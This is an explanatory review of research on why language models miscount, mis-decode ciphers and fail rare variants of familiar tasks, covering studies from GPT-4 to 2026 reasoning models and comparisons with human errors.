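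Some of the errors also depend on training that comes after next-word prediction. On lists of 10 to 15 common words, the Qwen model that failed on lists of eleven was 47 points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones before instruction tuning, and 77 points more accurate afterward. OLMo's tendency to give mid-sized numbers also grew stronger in later training. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis, which therefore looks like a significant omission for counting.

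The models seem to register how many items there are even when they miscount. A simple read-out from a model's internal state gave the correct count for 85% to 96% of its wrong answers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can hold the information for a correct answer and still write a different one. Splitting items into more tokens didn't make counting harder, since all seven models did better on random strings than on common words.

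Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on counting identical items. For each model, they found the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reached 317.

The typical model was nearly always right up to its limit, and then its accuracy collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. Below the limit, models made too few errors to show much effect of number frequency. Beyond it, answers that were wrong by more than ten often fell on round numbers, whatever the true count was. The theory predicts this for a model that has lost count and has to rely on its prior, although Dai and Fan did not measure how common the numbers are in text.

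Other mistakes fit the theory less well. Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave an answer exactly 100 too low, such as 187 for 287 items. Beyond its limit, 32 of its 47 errors were of this kind. The number 187 is no rounder than 287, and a preference for common numbers would not explain why the last two digits are right so often. The researchers suspected a slip in writing the digits, so they asked for the answer in words, but the same mistake still made up half of the errors.

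### How people count

None of these studies tested people, so the comparison with human counting relies on how people usually count. Someone counting a list points to each item in turn and adds one. A list of 30 takes one more step than a list of 29, so it should be very slightly harder. People who lose their place may skip an item or count one twice, but neither mistake makes round totals more likely. Dai and Fan remark that a person with a pencil has no limit on this kind of task.

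People favour round numbers when they estimate. Someone who glances at a crowd might say it has 200 people, but would hardly ever say 197. Estimating may be a fairer comparison than counting for a model that answers directly, since it can't write anything down first. If so, answering 30 for a list of 29 is a fairly human mistake, even if the model makes it for a different reason.

The Qwen model's errors are harder to match to human errors. A person who always counts ten words correctly would probably count eleven nearly as well, and a person who is only estimating would sometimes miscount ten words too.

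## Rare variants of familiar tasks

The comparison between shifts of 13 and 12 is a paired design, in which two tasks need the same steps but people write about one far more often. McCoy and colleagues built more pairs like this to see whether task probability also matters outside ciphers. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about equally well on both tasks in a pair, while one that has learned mostly from examples of the common task should do worse on the rare one.

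This reasoning only works if the rare task is no harder than the common one, which is difficult to establish without testing people.

### Four pairs

The first pair is Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan. Pig Latin is a secret "language" based on English. To put a word into Pig Latin, you move the consonants at its start to the end and add "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". Boar Etruscan, invented for the study, adds "uv" instead, so "main" becomes "ainmuv".

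In the second pair, the model forms a word from the first or second letters of seven other words. People often join first letters to make acronyms but rarely join second letters. The first letters of "penance aplenty rooster trample impasse envious subtext" spell "parties", and so do the second letters of "aplenty maestro precept strayed figment megaton ascetic". GPT-4 got the first right but answered "pleeget" to the second.

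The third pair consists of two formulas. Multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and many web pages give temperatures in both scales. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no particular use. With an input of 328, the two calculations are:

- 328 × 9/5 = 590.4, and 590.4 + 32 = 622.4
- 328 × 7/5 = 459.2, and 459.2 + 31 = 490.2

GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 to the first, but it answered 457.6 to the second.

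The last pair of tasks is sorting a list of 10 to 20 words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order. The phrase "in alphabetical order" appears about 95,000 times in C4, and "in reverse alphabetical order" appears 629 times. From these counts, the researchers estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common. The true ratio may be higher, since people often put lists in alphabetical order without mentioning it.

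GPT-4 did much better on the common task in every pair:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | Boar Etruscan | 13% |
| Joining letters | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

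All five models were significantly better at joining first letters and sorting in alphabetical order than at the rare variants of those tasks. Results for the other two pairs were less uniform. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 encoded almost nothing correctly in either Pig Latin or Boar Etruscan, so their scores could not reveal a difference between the two. Gemini also did badly on both formulas, and Llama did slightly but not significantly better on the temperature formula than on its rare variant.

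The models also translated both invented languages back into English. All five did better with Pig Latin, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Decoding is arguably the fairer test of task probability, because the correct answers are ordinary English sentences for both languages. In encoding, the rarer language also requires unusual outputs such as "ainmuv", so output probability may explain some of the larger gap. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier for models than producing one.

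Output probability can't explain the gap in the acronym task, because both versions had the same answers. The researchers also ran a version of the formula task with matching answers and different inputs, on which GPT-4 scored 44% with the temperature formula and 0% with the other formula, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

### Five endings for Pig Latin

Pig Latin also allows a more gradual comparison, because people disagree about what to do with words that begin with a vowel. Some turn "and" into "andway", while others say "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". All of these versions treat words that begin with a consonant in the same way. McCoy and colleagues counted how many passages about Pig Latin used each ending in C4 and in the Pile, and added a fifth ending that appeared in neither:

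| Ending for words that begin with a vowel | Passages in the Pile | Passages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| way | 68 | 32 |
| ay | 46 | 22 |
| yay | 26 | 12 |
| hay | 8 | 9 |
| say | 0 | 0 |

The request always specified the ending and included an example sentence. Among the four endings that people use, GPT-4's encoding accuracy rose with the ending's frequency, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common. Frequency significantly affected encoding accuracy for every model except Llama 3, but it significantly affected translation back into English only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0.

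One of the test sentences was "in times of crisis, art should be pragmatic." In the three least common versions, "in" should have become "inyay", "inhay" or "insay", but GPT-4 wrote "inay" each time. These mistakes look like regularised answers, since "inay" has a more common ending. GPT-4 also got "pragmatic" wrong in all five versions, for example by writing "ragmaticpay" instead of "agmaticpray". Such mistakes lower the score whatever the ending, which helps explain why even the best score was only 42%.

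The counts are small, with 148 passages in the Pile and 75 in C4, but the endings rank in the same order in both collections. But a 2003 survey of speakers by Vaux and Nevins found "ay" more common than "way". Speech may therefore differ from online writing, which is what the models learned from.

### Changing one rule of a task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues used a similar design at about the same time. They took eleven tasks that people usually do under standard conditions, such as adding in base 10, and changed one of the conditions to create what they call counterfactual tasks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude, and Google's PaLM-2.

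A model might fail an altered task because it ignores the instruction about the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9, which has no digit 9.

The arithmetic test consisted of 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers in each base. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9. When the models answered directly, they scored:

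| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 7% | 100% | 4% | 18% |
| Claude | 22% | 0% | 100% | 7% | 32% |
| PaLM-2 | 6% | 2% | 99% | 3% | 23% |

GPT-4 scored at least 90% on the comprehension check in every base. It could usually count in base 9 even though it got most of the sums wrong. The other three models did much worse on the check in the unusual bases. Claude, for instance, scored 48% in base 9, so its low score on the sums may partly reflect a failure to follow the instruction.

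GPT-4's score of 23% in base 9 is far better than guessing. It improved a great deal when the researchers gave it examples and had it work step by step. With 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose from 39% to 88% in base 9 and from 57% to 87% in base 11. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But if 16 examples can remove most of the gap, GPT-4 probably had some general method of adding that it did not reliably apply in unfamiliar bases. The researchers say that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

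The programming test used Python, which numbers items from 0, so item 4 of the string "qrstu" is "u". The researchers described an invented language, ThonPy, that is identical except that it numbers items from 1, which makes item 4 "t". They then asked the models what short programs would output. On the 113 cases where the two languages give different results, GPT-4 was right 58% of the time for Python and 19% for ThonPy.

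GPT-4 passed 78% of the comprehension checks for ThonPy, compared with 95% for Python. GPT-3.5 passed only 21% and Claude 31%. Both mostly failed to apply the new rule even to very simple cases, so the test shows little about how well they could follow it in a longer program. Wu and colleagues also had the models write programs. On 53 problems where the numbering matters, GPT-4's programs passed the tests 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

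In the chess test, the comprehension check rules out a misunderstanding more convincingly. The models had to judge whether four-move openings were legal, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 74% with the usual starting position. When the researchers swapped the knights and bishops, it scored exactly 50%, although it correctly answered every question about where those pieces now started.

Altered versions were not always harder. In one task, the models worked out the coordinates of objects from compass directions. PaLM-2 scored 90% with the usual directions, 88% with north and south swapped, and 93% with the whole map turned upside down. Wu and colleagues point out that in some programming tools for drawing, the vertical axis points down, so a model may have seen many examples of a flipped map. GPT-4's score, however, fell from 79% to 57% with north and south swapped, and to 6% with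 the map upside down.

McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of their own findings. An altered task departs from a default, which is nearly always the more common version, but task probability can also matter where there is no default. For example, people don't usually think of (9/5)x + 32 as the standard formula from which (7/5)x + 31 departs. The two studies share no tasks, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, Wu and colleagues judged which conditions were common without counting them in a collection of text.

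### Are the rare versions simply harder?

Neither study tested people, so the models may have done worse on the rare tasks because those tasks are harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Base 11 has one more digit to handle than base 10, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Wu and colleagues expect people to make more mistakes on altered tasks under time pressure, but not when they have enough time to think and check their work. McCoy and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes do better on a practised task than on a similar new one.

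The objection is weakest for Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan. A person who can add "ay" to a word can add "uv", though someone used to Pig Latin might occasionally use the old ending by mistake. Choosing between "way" and "hay" makes even less difference.

The two formulas are also nearly equal in difficulty with pen and paper, since both need one multiplication, one division and one addition. A person can multiply by 9/5 more easily by doubling the number and subtracting a tenth of the result. They may also remember a few common temperatures, but the inputs ranged from 0 to 999. Neither advantage is large enough to suggest that someone who could use the first formula would always fail with the second.

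Joining second letters is probably a little harder for people than joining first letters, because they have much more practice at picking out first letters and have to look past them to the second. Still, anyone who can spell could do it, and it's hard to imagine a person's accuracy falling from 76% to 3%.

A token's first letter could be easier for models to extract than its second, which would also make the second-letter task harder. The spelling test doesn't rule this out, because the models had always written a word's first letter before they had to give the second. If this is the cause, the gap is still non-human, but task probability explains less of it.

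The objection that people also find the rare variant harder applies most to sorting in reverse alphabetical order. People learn the alphabet in one direction, and many would have to think for a moment about which letter comes before q. They can instead sort the list in the usual order and then copy it from bottom to top, which takes longer but should not cause many more errors. A model that answers directly has nowhere to write the sorted list before reversing it.

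As a control, McCoy and colleagues had the models sort numbers. Web pages mention descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, a far smaller difference than for words. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and GPT-3.5 scored 66% and 58%. Neither difference was significant, so reversing an order is not difficult for these models in general. But people also find counting backwards easier than reciting the alphabet backwards, so this control does not show that the two word-sorting tasks are equally hard for people.

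Several of the altered tasks are clearly harder for people. Most adults know by heart that 7 + 5 is 12 but would have to work out that it is 13 in base 9. Programmers who switch between languages that count from 0 and languages that count from 1 also make off-by-one errors. A lower score on these tasks is therefore not in itself a non-human error.

Comparisons between two altered versions are better evidence, because both are unfamiliar to most people. Base 16 needs six extra digits, usually written A to F, and is much further from base 10 than base 9 or 11 is. A person new to all three would probably find it the hardest. Yet when answering directly, all four models did better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11. Programmers often use base 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare.

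Guitar chords give a similar result. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 where to place the fingers for 120 chords, with the strings tuned normally or differently. Guitarists often lower the bottom string from E to D, a change of two semitones. Raising it to F is a smaller change, but few guitarists do it. GPT-4 got 48% of the chords right in the standard tuning, 23% with the string lowered to D, and 12% with it raised to F. If only the size of the change mattered, GPT-4 would have done better with F than with D. For most other tunings, though, accuracy fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one, so similarity to the standard tuning also matters.

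### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Letter-string analogies provide more conclusive evidence, because several researchers have given the same problems to people and models. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved letter-string analogies, along with several other kinds of analogy, about as well as people did. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023). They were concerned that such problems might resemble material in the training text, so they gave people and GPT-3 a "fictional alphabet" that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then b f z t should change to b f z n, because w follows k and n follows t in this alphabet.

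Hodel and West also made some problems harder by moving two places instead of one, so that x y l k changes to x y l b. The rule is just as simple as in the normal alphabet, and the prompt includes the new alphabet so a solver can look up the letters. GPT-3 did worse on these problems than on the original ones.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a similar test in 2024. On simple problems, people's accuracy stayed high when the alphabet changed, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Their paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to alphabets made of symbols and added comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues. For the simplest problems, in which only the letters differ between the example and the question, Lewis and Mitchell collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from each GPT model.

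People grew up with the normal alphabet and the models were trained on it, but people adapted to the new one much better. This partly answers the objection that the altered problems were simply harder, because in that case people's accuracy should have fallen by about as much as the models' did.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accept that the models did worse but dispute the reason. They argue that the altered problems require a model to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which involves counting. Models are known to count badly, so they may fail at this step even if they can reason by analogy. They also point out that the original study included a new kind of puzzle with digits in unusual orders, on which GPT-3 did better than people. Similar puzzles were unlikely to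 have been in GPT-3's training text.

To test the explanation, Webb and colleagues gave Hodel and West's problems to a newer version of GPT-4 and to 196 people, six each. About half of the people saw problems with steps of one place, and the rest saw steps of two. People did significantly better than GPT-4 when it could give only an answer. When GPT-4 could write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the positions of letters, the researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4 and people.

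Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's remaining errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study. Steps of two places were harder than steps of one for both people and GPT-4 without code. So GPT-4's difficulties partly matched people's, although it was less accurate overall.

The reply makes it less likely that GPT-4 was just repeating analogies from its training text. A model that had only memorised answers in the normal alphabet would have gained little from a list of letter positions in a new one. But the counting explanation fits less well when the last letter moves just one place, because a person can find that letter in the list and read off the next one without counting.

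The evidence for human-level accuracy is also fairly weak. GPT-4 solved only 120 problems with code, so a real gap of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. When GPT-4 refused to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, the researchers reran the problem until it gave an answer.

Whichever explanation is right, GPT-4 still does worse than people when it answers directly. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people do not need to write code to find a letter in a list. If GPT-4 failed because it could not reliably do this without code, its errors still had a non-human source, since people handle that step much better. This would be a narrower problem than an inability to reason by analogy, and a tool or a different way of answering might fix it.

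The experiment cannot show that the improvement came from running code. In one condition GPT-4 had to reply with the answer alone, while in the other it usually wrote a long explanation as well as running code. Writing out the intermediate steps might have been enough to improve its answers.

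## What changes when the model reasons step by step

To decode a message reliably, a person would work through it on paper one letter at a time. A model can do something similar by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text that the model continues. In theory, this should make the prior probability of the output matter less, because a model's prediction of a single letter can be nearly certain even when its prediction of a whole sentence is not.

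### Seven-letter words

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest version of Llama 3.1 single coded words to decode. Each original word had seven letters and exactly two GPT-4 tokens, so that differences in tokenization would not distort the comparison. They used GPT-2 to rank the words by probability and picked five groups, evenly spaced from most to least probable. The most probable group included "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least probable included strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". They tested GPT-4 on 100 words from each group at every shift from 1 to 25, or 12,500 coded words in all.

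The request worked through the word "stay" letter by letter and asked the model to do the same with a new word. Prabhakar and colleagues considered four ways in which a model might do this, each with its own pattern of scores:

| How the model decodes | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| It follows the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| It follows the rule but sometimes slips while counting | Lower when there are more places to count |
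| It has memorised particular ciphers | Much higher at common shifts, especially 13 |
| It picks the most probable answer given the coded text | Higher for probable words |

A model could combine several of these. The second pattern also depends on which direction the model counts. A model that only counts backwards should do worst at a shift of 25, while one that takes the shorter direction should do as well at 25 as at 1.

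GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy when it decoded shift ciphers step by step, compared with zero at most shifts when it answered directly. The 32% average rules out exact rule-following, but the other three patterns all appeared. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts. It also spiked at 13, even though that shift needs the most counting. At that shift, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

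A logistic regression on GPT-4's answers confirmed this. Output probability, the frequency of the shift in web text, the size of the shift and the number of places to count in the shorter direction had significant effects. Input probability was not among the significant factors. The p-values were below 10⁻¹⁵, but they don't show how large each effect is, because with thousands of trials even a modest effect can produce a tiny p-value.

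The decline from 1 to 12 is the most humanlike part of the results, since a person who counts further also has more chances to make a mistake. Some of GPT-4's errors also resemble human ones. For a shift of 20, the correct letter is 20 places back or 6 places forward. GPT-4 sometimes went 6 places back, as a person might after finding the shortcut and then forgetting which way to count.

Shifting a letter in the wrong direction doesn't change the answer when the shift is 13, because both directions lead to the same letter. That could explain part of the spike in accuracy at 13 without any memorisation. To find out how much, we need to check the steps separately from the final answers.

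### Correct steps and wrong answers

After writing seven letters in its chain of thought, the model has to join them into a word. Prabhakar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's answer matched its own letters. Each row of this table covers 100 words:

| Correct answer and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
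| Probable word, shift of 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Improbable word, shift of 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Probable word, shift of 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable word, shift of 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4's steps were about equally accurate for probable and improbable words. With a shift of 4, it wrote all seven letters correctly for 26 probable words and 21 improbable ones, and with a shift of 13, it did so for 16 of each. But its final answers were right for 53 probable words and 8 improbable ones at a shift of 4, and for 70 and 26 at a shift of 13. So at these two shifts, nearly all of the effect of output probability arose when GPT-4 joined the letters into a final answer.

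When decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 4, GPT-4 spelled out 21 improbable words correctly in its steps but then gave a different answer for 14 of them. A model might, for example, write s, t, a, z in its steps and then answer "stay". This tendency to favor common words helps when the correct word is common and the steps contain a mistake. At the same shift, GPT-4 made mistakes in the steps for 74 probable words but still answered 34 of them correctly.

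These answers are regularised, and they are easier to call non-human than the ones GPT-4 gave when answering directly. A person who had already written down seven letters would normally copy them, however odd the word looked, but nobody has tested people on this task.

The spike at 13 also comes largely from the final answers. The researchers suggest that at this shift GPT-4 could either use the letters in its steps or go straight from the coded word to the answer, as it had learned to do in training. At a less common shift such as 4, it may only have been able to use the letters. At shift 13, GPT-4 even gave the correct answer for 19 improbable words after making mistakes in the steps. It is very unlikely to have seen strings like "xcbrouw" in coded form before, so it had probably learned the letter pairs for this shift as well as some whole words.

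The two shifts in the table may not be typical. The researchers report that, across all the shifts, GPT-4's answers were generally less accurate than its steps, especially for improbable words.

### What the written steps contribute

Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers instead of letters. For example, the sequence 5, 6, 13, 11 with a shift of 13 becomes 18, 19, 0, 24. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at this, so the main obstacle can't have been the arithmetic or continuing from the other end of the alphabet. With numbers, there is also no similar-looking common word for GPT-4 to write in place of the correct answer.

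The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the number version of the request included the formula. When the researchers added the formula and the position of every letter to the letter version, GPT-4 decoded words better, but accuracy still depended on the shift and was highest at 13. The missing formula therefore explains only part of the difference.

In another test, GPT-4 was told to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead. Its accuracy fell to about the level of direct answering, so it needed the letters themselves in the text, and extra steps without them did not help. Many of its wrong answers were words such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript", similar to the earlier mistake of writing "decryption" for "decision".

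GPT-4 did about as well with a flawed worked example as with a correct one, whether the example contained random letters or used a shift of 14 instead of the requested 13. GPT-4 seems to have used the example for the format of its steps and relied on its training for their content.

### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 wrote these steps because it was told to. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, produces a chain of thought by default. It was released in preview form in September 2024, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier experiments on that version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. They left out the tasks with the most examples because o1 was expensive to run.

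Output probability still affected o1's accuracy on all four tasks used to test for this effect: decoding ciphers, translating from Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists. On ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. GPT-4, answering directly, had scored 51% and 13%, respectively.

For o1, the odds of a correct answer were about 13 times higher on the most probable sentences than on the least probable, compared with about 7 times higher for GPT-4. With around 100 sentences in each set, these two ratios could easily differ by chance, but there is no sign that training o1 to reason made it less sensitive to output probability on this task.

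Task probability, by contrast, had little effect. o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks tested, including those on which GPT-4 had done much worse with the rare version. For example, o1 formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% from second letters.

### Ceiling effects

Scores this high leave almost no room for a difference to show, a problem called a ceiling effect. Suppose a rare task always halves the odds of a correct answer. A model that scores 50% on the common task would then score 33% on the rare one, which is easy to see in a test with a few hundred items. But a model that scores 99% on the common task would score 98% on the rare one, and the same test would probably miss the difference. Floor effects are the same problem near 0%, as with Gemini 1.0's cipher scores.

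McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with the letter i, so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

On shift ciphers, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the sentences were highly probable, but it did better with a shift of 13 when they were less probable. This is better evidence of a non-human pattern than the sorting result, because people should find a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13, but they probably do find reverse alphabetical order harder than alphabetical order.

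The equal scores on the original tasks therefore don't show that o1 had stopped being sensitive to task probability. The researchers did not try harder versions of the other three pairs, so we don't know whether a difference would have appeared there too.

### Thinking tokens as a measure of difficulty

Users of o1 cannot see its chain of thought, but OpenAI reports how many tokens the chain contains. The number of these "thinking tokens" indicates how hard a task is for the model even when accuracy is near 100%, much as response time does for people.

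On all four tasks in the test of output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, although its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for each version.

It is less clear what the extra tokens do. The July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several reasons for doubt. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some openly available reasoning models had little effect on the answers to maths questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get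 worse. William Merrill and colleagues got useful results using strings of dots as the extra tokens.

Training may explain why the result with dots differs from the asterisk test on GPT-4. Prabhakar and colleagues note that models can use such filler when specifically trained to, and GPT-4 apparently had not been. The role of the steps also varies between current models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual steps were necessary for the answer. On five of six tasks, the figure was 74% to 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model. It was below 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4.

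A higher token count from o1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the problem required more steps. Some of the extra text could come from repeatedly checking an answer that was already correct. Although o1's steps are hidden, other reasoning models do this when the correct answer looks wrong.

### Random words and noisy messages

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested several models on 25 ordinary English texts and 25 texts made of random nonsense words, such as "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4, wrote out every letter as it decoded them. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts, but 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense ones.

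This fits the earlier finding that output probability matters even when the model writes out its steps. However, the nonsense texts may also have differed in length or in how they split into tokens. Each score comes from only 25 texts, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, though the gaps are too large to be chance.

Output probability cannot explain the results for encoding, because the correct answer is gibberish whether the input is English or nonsense. GPT-4o answered these questions without writing any steps. With a shift of 3, it correctly encoded 64% of the English texts and only 4% of the nonsense ones, a much larger gap than GPT-4 had shown. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words, which is plausible for such a common shift. At shifts of 6 and 9, it scored close to zero on both kinds of text.

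QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solved none of the problems that involved decoding nonsense words. It often wrote that its answer must be wrong because the result was not English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also wrote that its answer must be wrong for this reason, but it decoded the one nonsense text it was given. It failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe". In one attempt it ended the second word with "hz" instead of "zh", which is no more like English than the correct answer.

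Doubting a nonsensical result is often reasonable. A person who decoded a message and got "rakibo" would probably check their work. But if they got the same letters again, most people would accept the result, especially if they knew the decoding rule.

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested models on more realistic messages, such as personal records and financial data, encrypted with nine ciphers. The models often replaced a word with a synonym. A synonym usually has different letters, so the models must have been decoding part of the message and guessing the rest from its meaning.

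To see how much the models relied on such guesses, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.17% to 25.08%, and the score of the reasoning model o1-mini fell from 24.25% to 5.83%, a larger proportional drop.

In these tests, however, the models had to work out the cipher from three examples. When the researchers named the cipher in a separate test, DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.81 percentage points and o1-mini gained 14.49. Many of the reasoning models' errors on this benchmark therefore come from failing to identify the rule, and noise may also make the rule harder to identify. The drop in accuracy is consistent with an effect of output probability, but these tests don't isolate that effect.

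### Newer results

Reasoning models now do very well on the simplest version of the task. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on the seven-letter words from the 2024 study, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting, getting about ten of the 625 words wrong, and 93.6% at its lowest.

But the test words all came from the most probable group. The result shows that o3-mini can usually apply any shift, including the rare ones, but not whether it does worse on improbable words. o3-mini is also an early 2025 model, even though the paper is from May 2026.

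In this study, o3-mini's accuracy at the highest setting fell to 24.64% with one type of instruction. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers in the wrong format, so the score is a poor measure of how well the model can decode.

*Rashid* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on coded text in several languages without telling it the cipher. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. English is the most common language on the web, so this error resembles GPT-4's tendency to answer with famous quotations when it could not decode a message. But English is also a reasonable first guess without better evidence, and the study did not compare likely and unlikely messages.

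Other tests of recent models involve copying, where the correct answer is already in the request. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three miscopied a substantial share, and accuracy on the longer strings often fell well below 50%.

The researchers tested strings of 1,000 symbols that repeated a short block, and changed some symbols at random to break up the pattern. The models copied the irregular strings better than the regular ones. If output probability caused these errors, the regular strings should have been easier because they are more predictable. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with letters. Leading models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of the same letter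 they sometimes stopped too early or continued far too long.

Both papers propose the same explanation. A model appears to find its place in the original by looking for the last few symbols it wrote, and then copies whatever comes next. This works in a random string, where a short sequence rarely occurs twice, but not in a repetitive one. People also lose their place when copying a long row of zeros, so it isn't obvious that this is a non-human error pattern.

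These results show limits to what output probability can explain. A random string is extremely improbable as text, yet current models can copy one with hardly any mistakes. The theory allows for this, because when a model copies a random string, there is little doubt about which letter comes next. But the failures on repetitive strings show that models can fail at even simple deterministic tasks for reasons that have little to do with how common the answer is.

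### Has the bias disappeared?

Newer models could plausibly have lost the bias. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer however unlikely it is as text, and if a model reliably works letter by letter, the prior has little left to influence. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the collapse in accuracy on certain reasoning problems that Apple researchers reported in 2025, but that is a different weakness from sensitivity to improbable answers.

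The other possibility is that the bias remains but is visible in accuracy only where models still make mistakes. The o1 results support this. The accuracy differences between common and rare tasks disappeared when accuracy was near 100% and returned when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. Token counts differed between common and rare tasks even when accuracy was equal.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could survive training to reason. The model still generates its answer as text, so it may still be biased toward probable text, as GPT-4 was when it joined its letters. It may also be more likely to generate chains of thought that end in a plausible answer. The doubts that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about nonsense words illustrate how this could happen.

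The second possibility is clearly better supported for o1. The question remains open for the leading models of 2026, because none of the 2026 studies described here changes the probability of the answer while keeping the rest of a deterministic task the same.

A test that could detect a small difference in accuracy between probable and improbable sentences would need harder problems or many more of them. Suppose a model gets 1% of probable sentences wrong and 2% of improbable ones. With 100 sentences in each set, as in the original study, it would make about one error on the probable set and two on the improbable set, too few to establish a difference. Researchers would need more than 2,000 sentences in each set to detect it reliably. They could also check how many of the wrong answers are regularised.

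The difference matters even for a model that is rarely wrong, because its remaining errors would be concentrated in unusual text. Li and colleagues found that both chat models and reasoning models often made mistakes when decoding names, a common kind of unusual text.

### Letting a program do the work

McCoy and colleagues also suggest giving the model a component that does not rely on probability, such as one that runs Python code. A program that moves each letter back 12 places does the same thing whether the message is a news headline or gibberish.

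Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher and also to state the answer. The stated answers were no better than those it gave to other types of request, and they were still better for English than for nonsense words. But when the researchers ran the programs, every one gave the correct output, for every shift and both kinds of text. GPT-4o had therefore written the rule correctly in code even when it failed to apply it in its stated answer.

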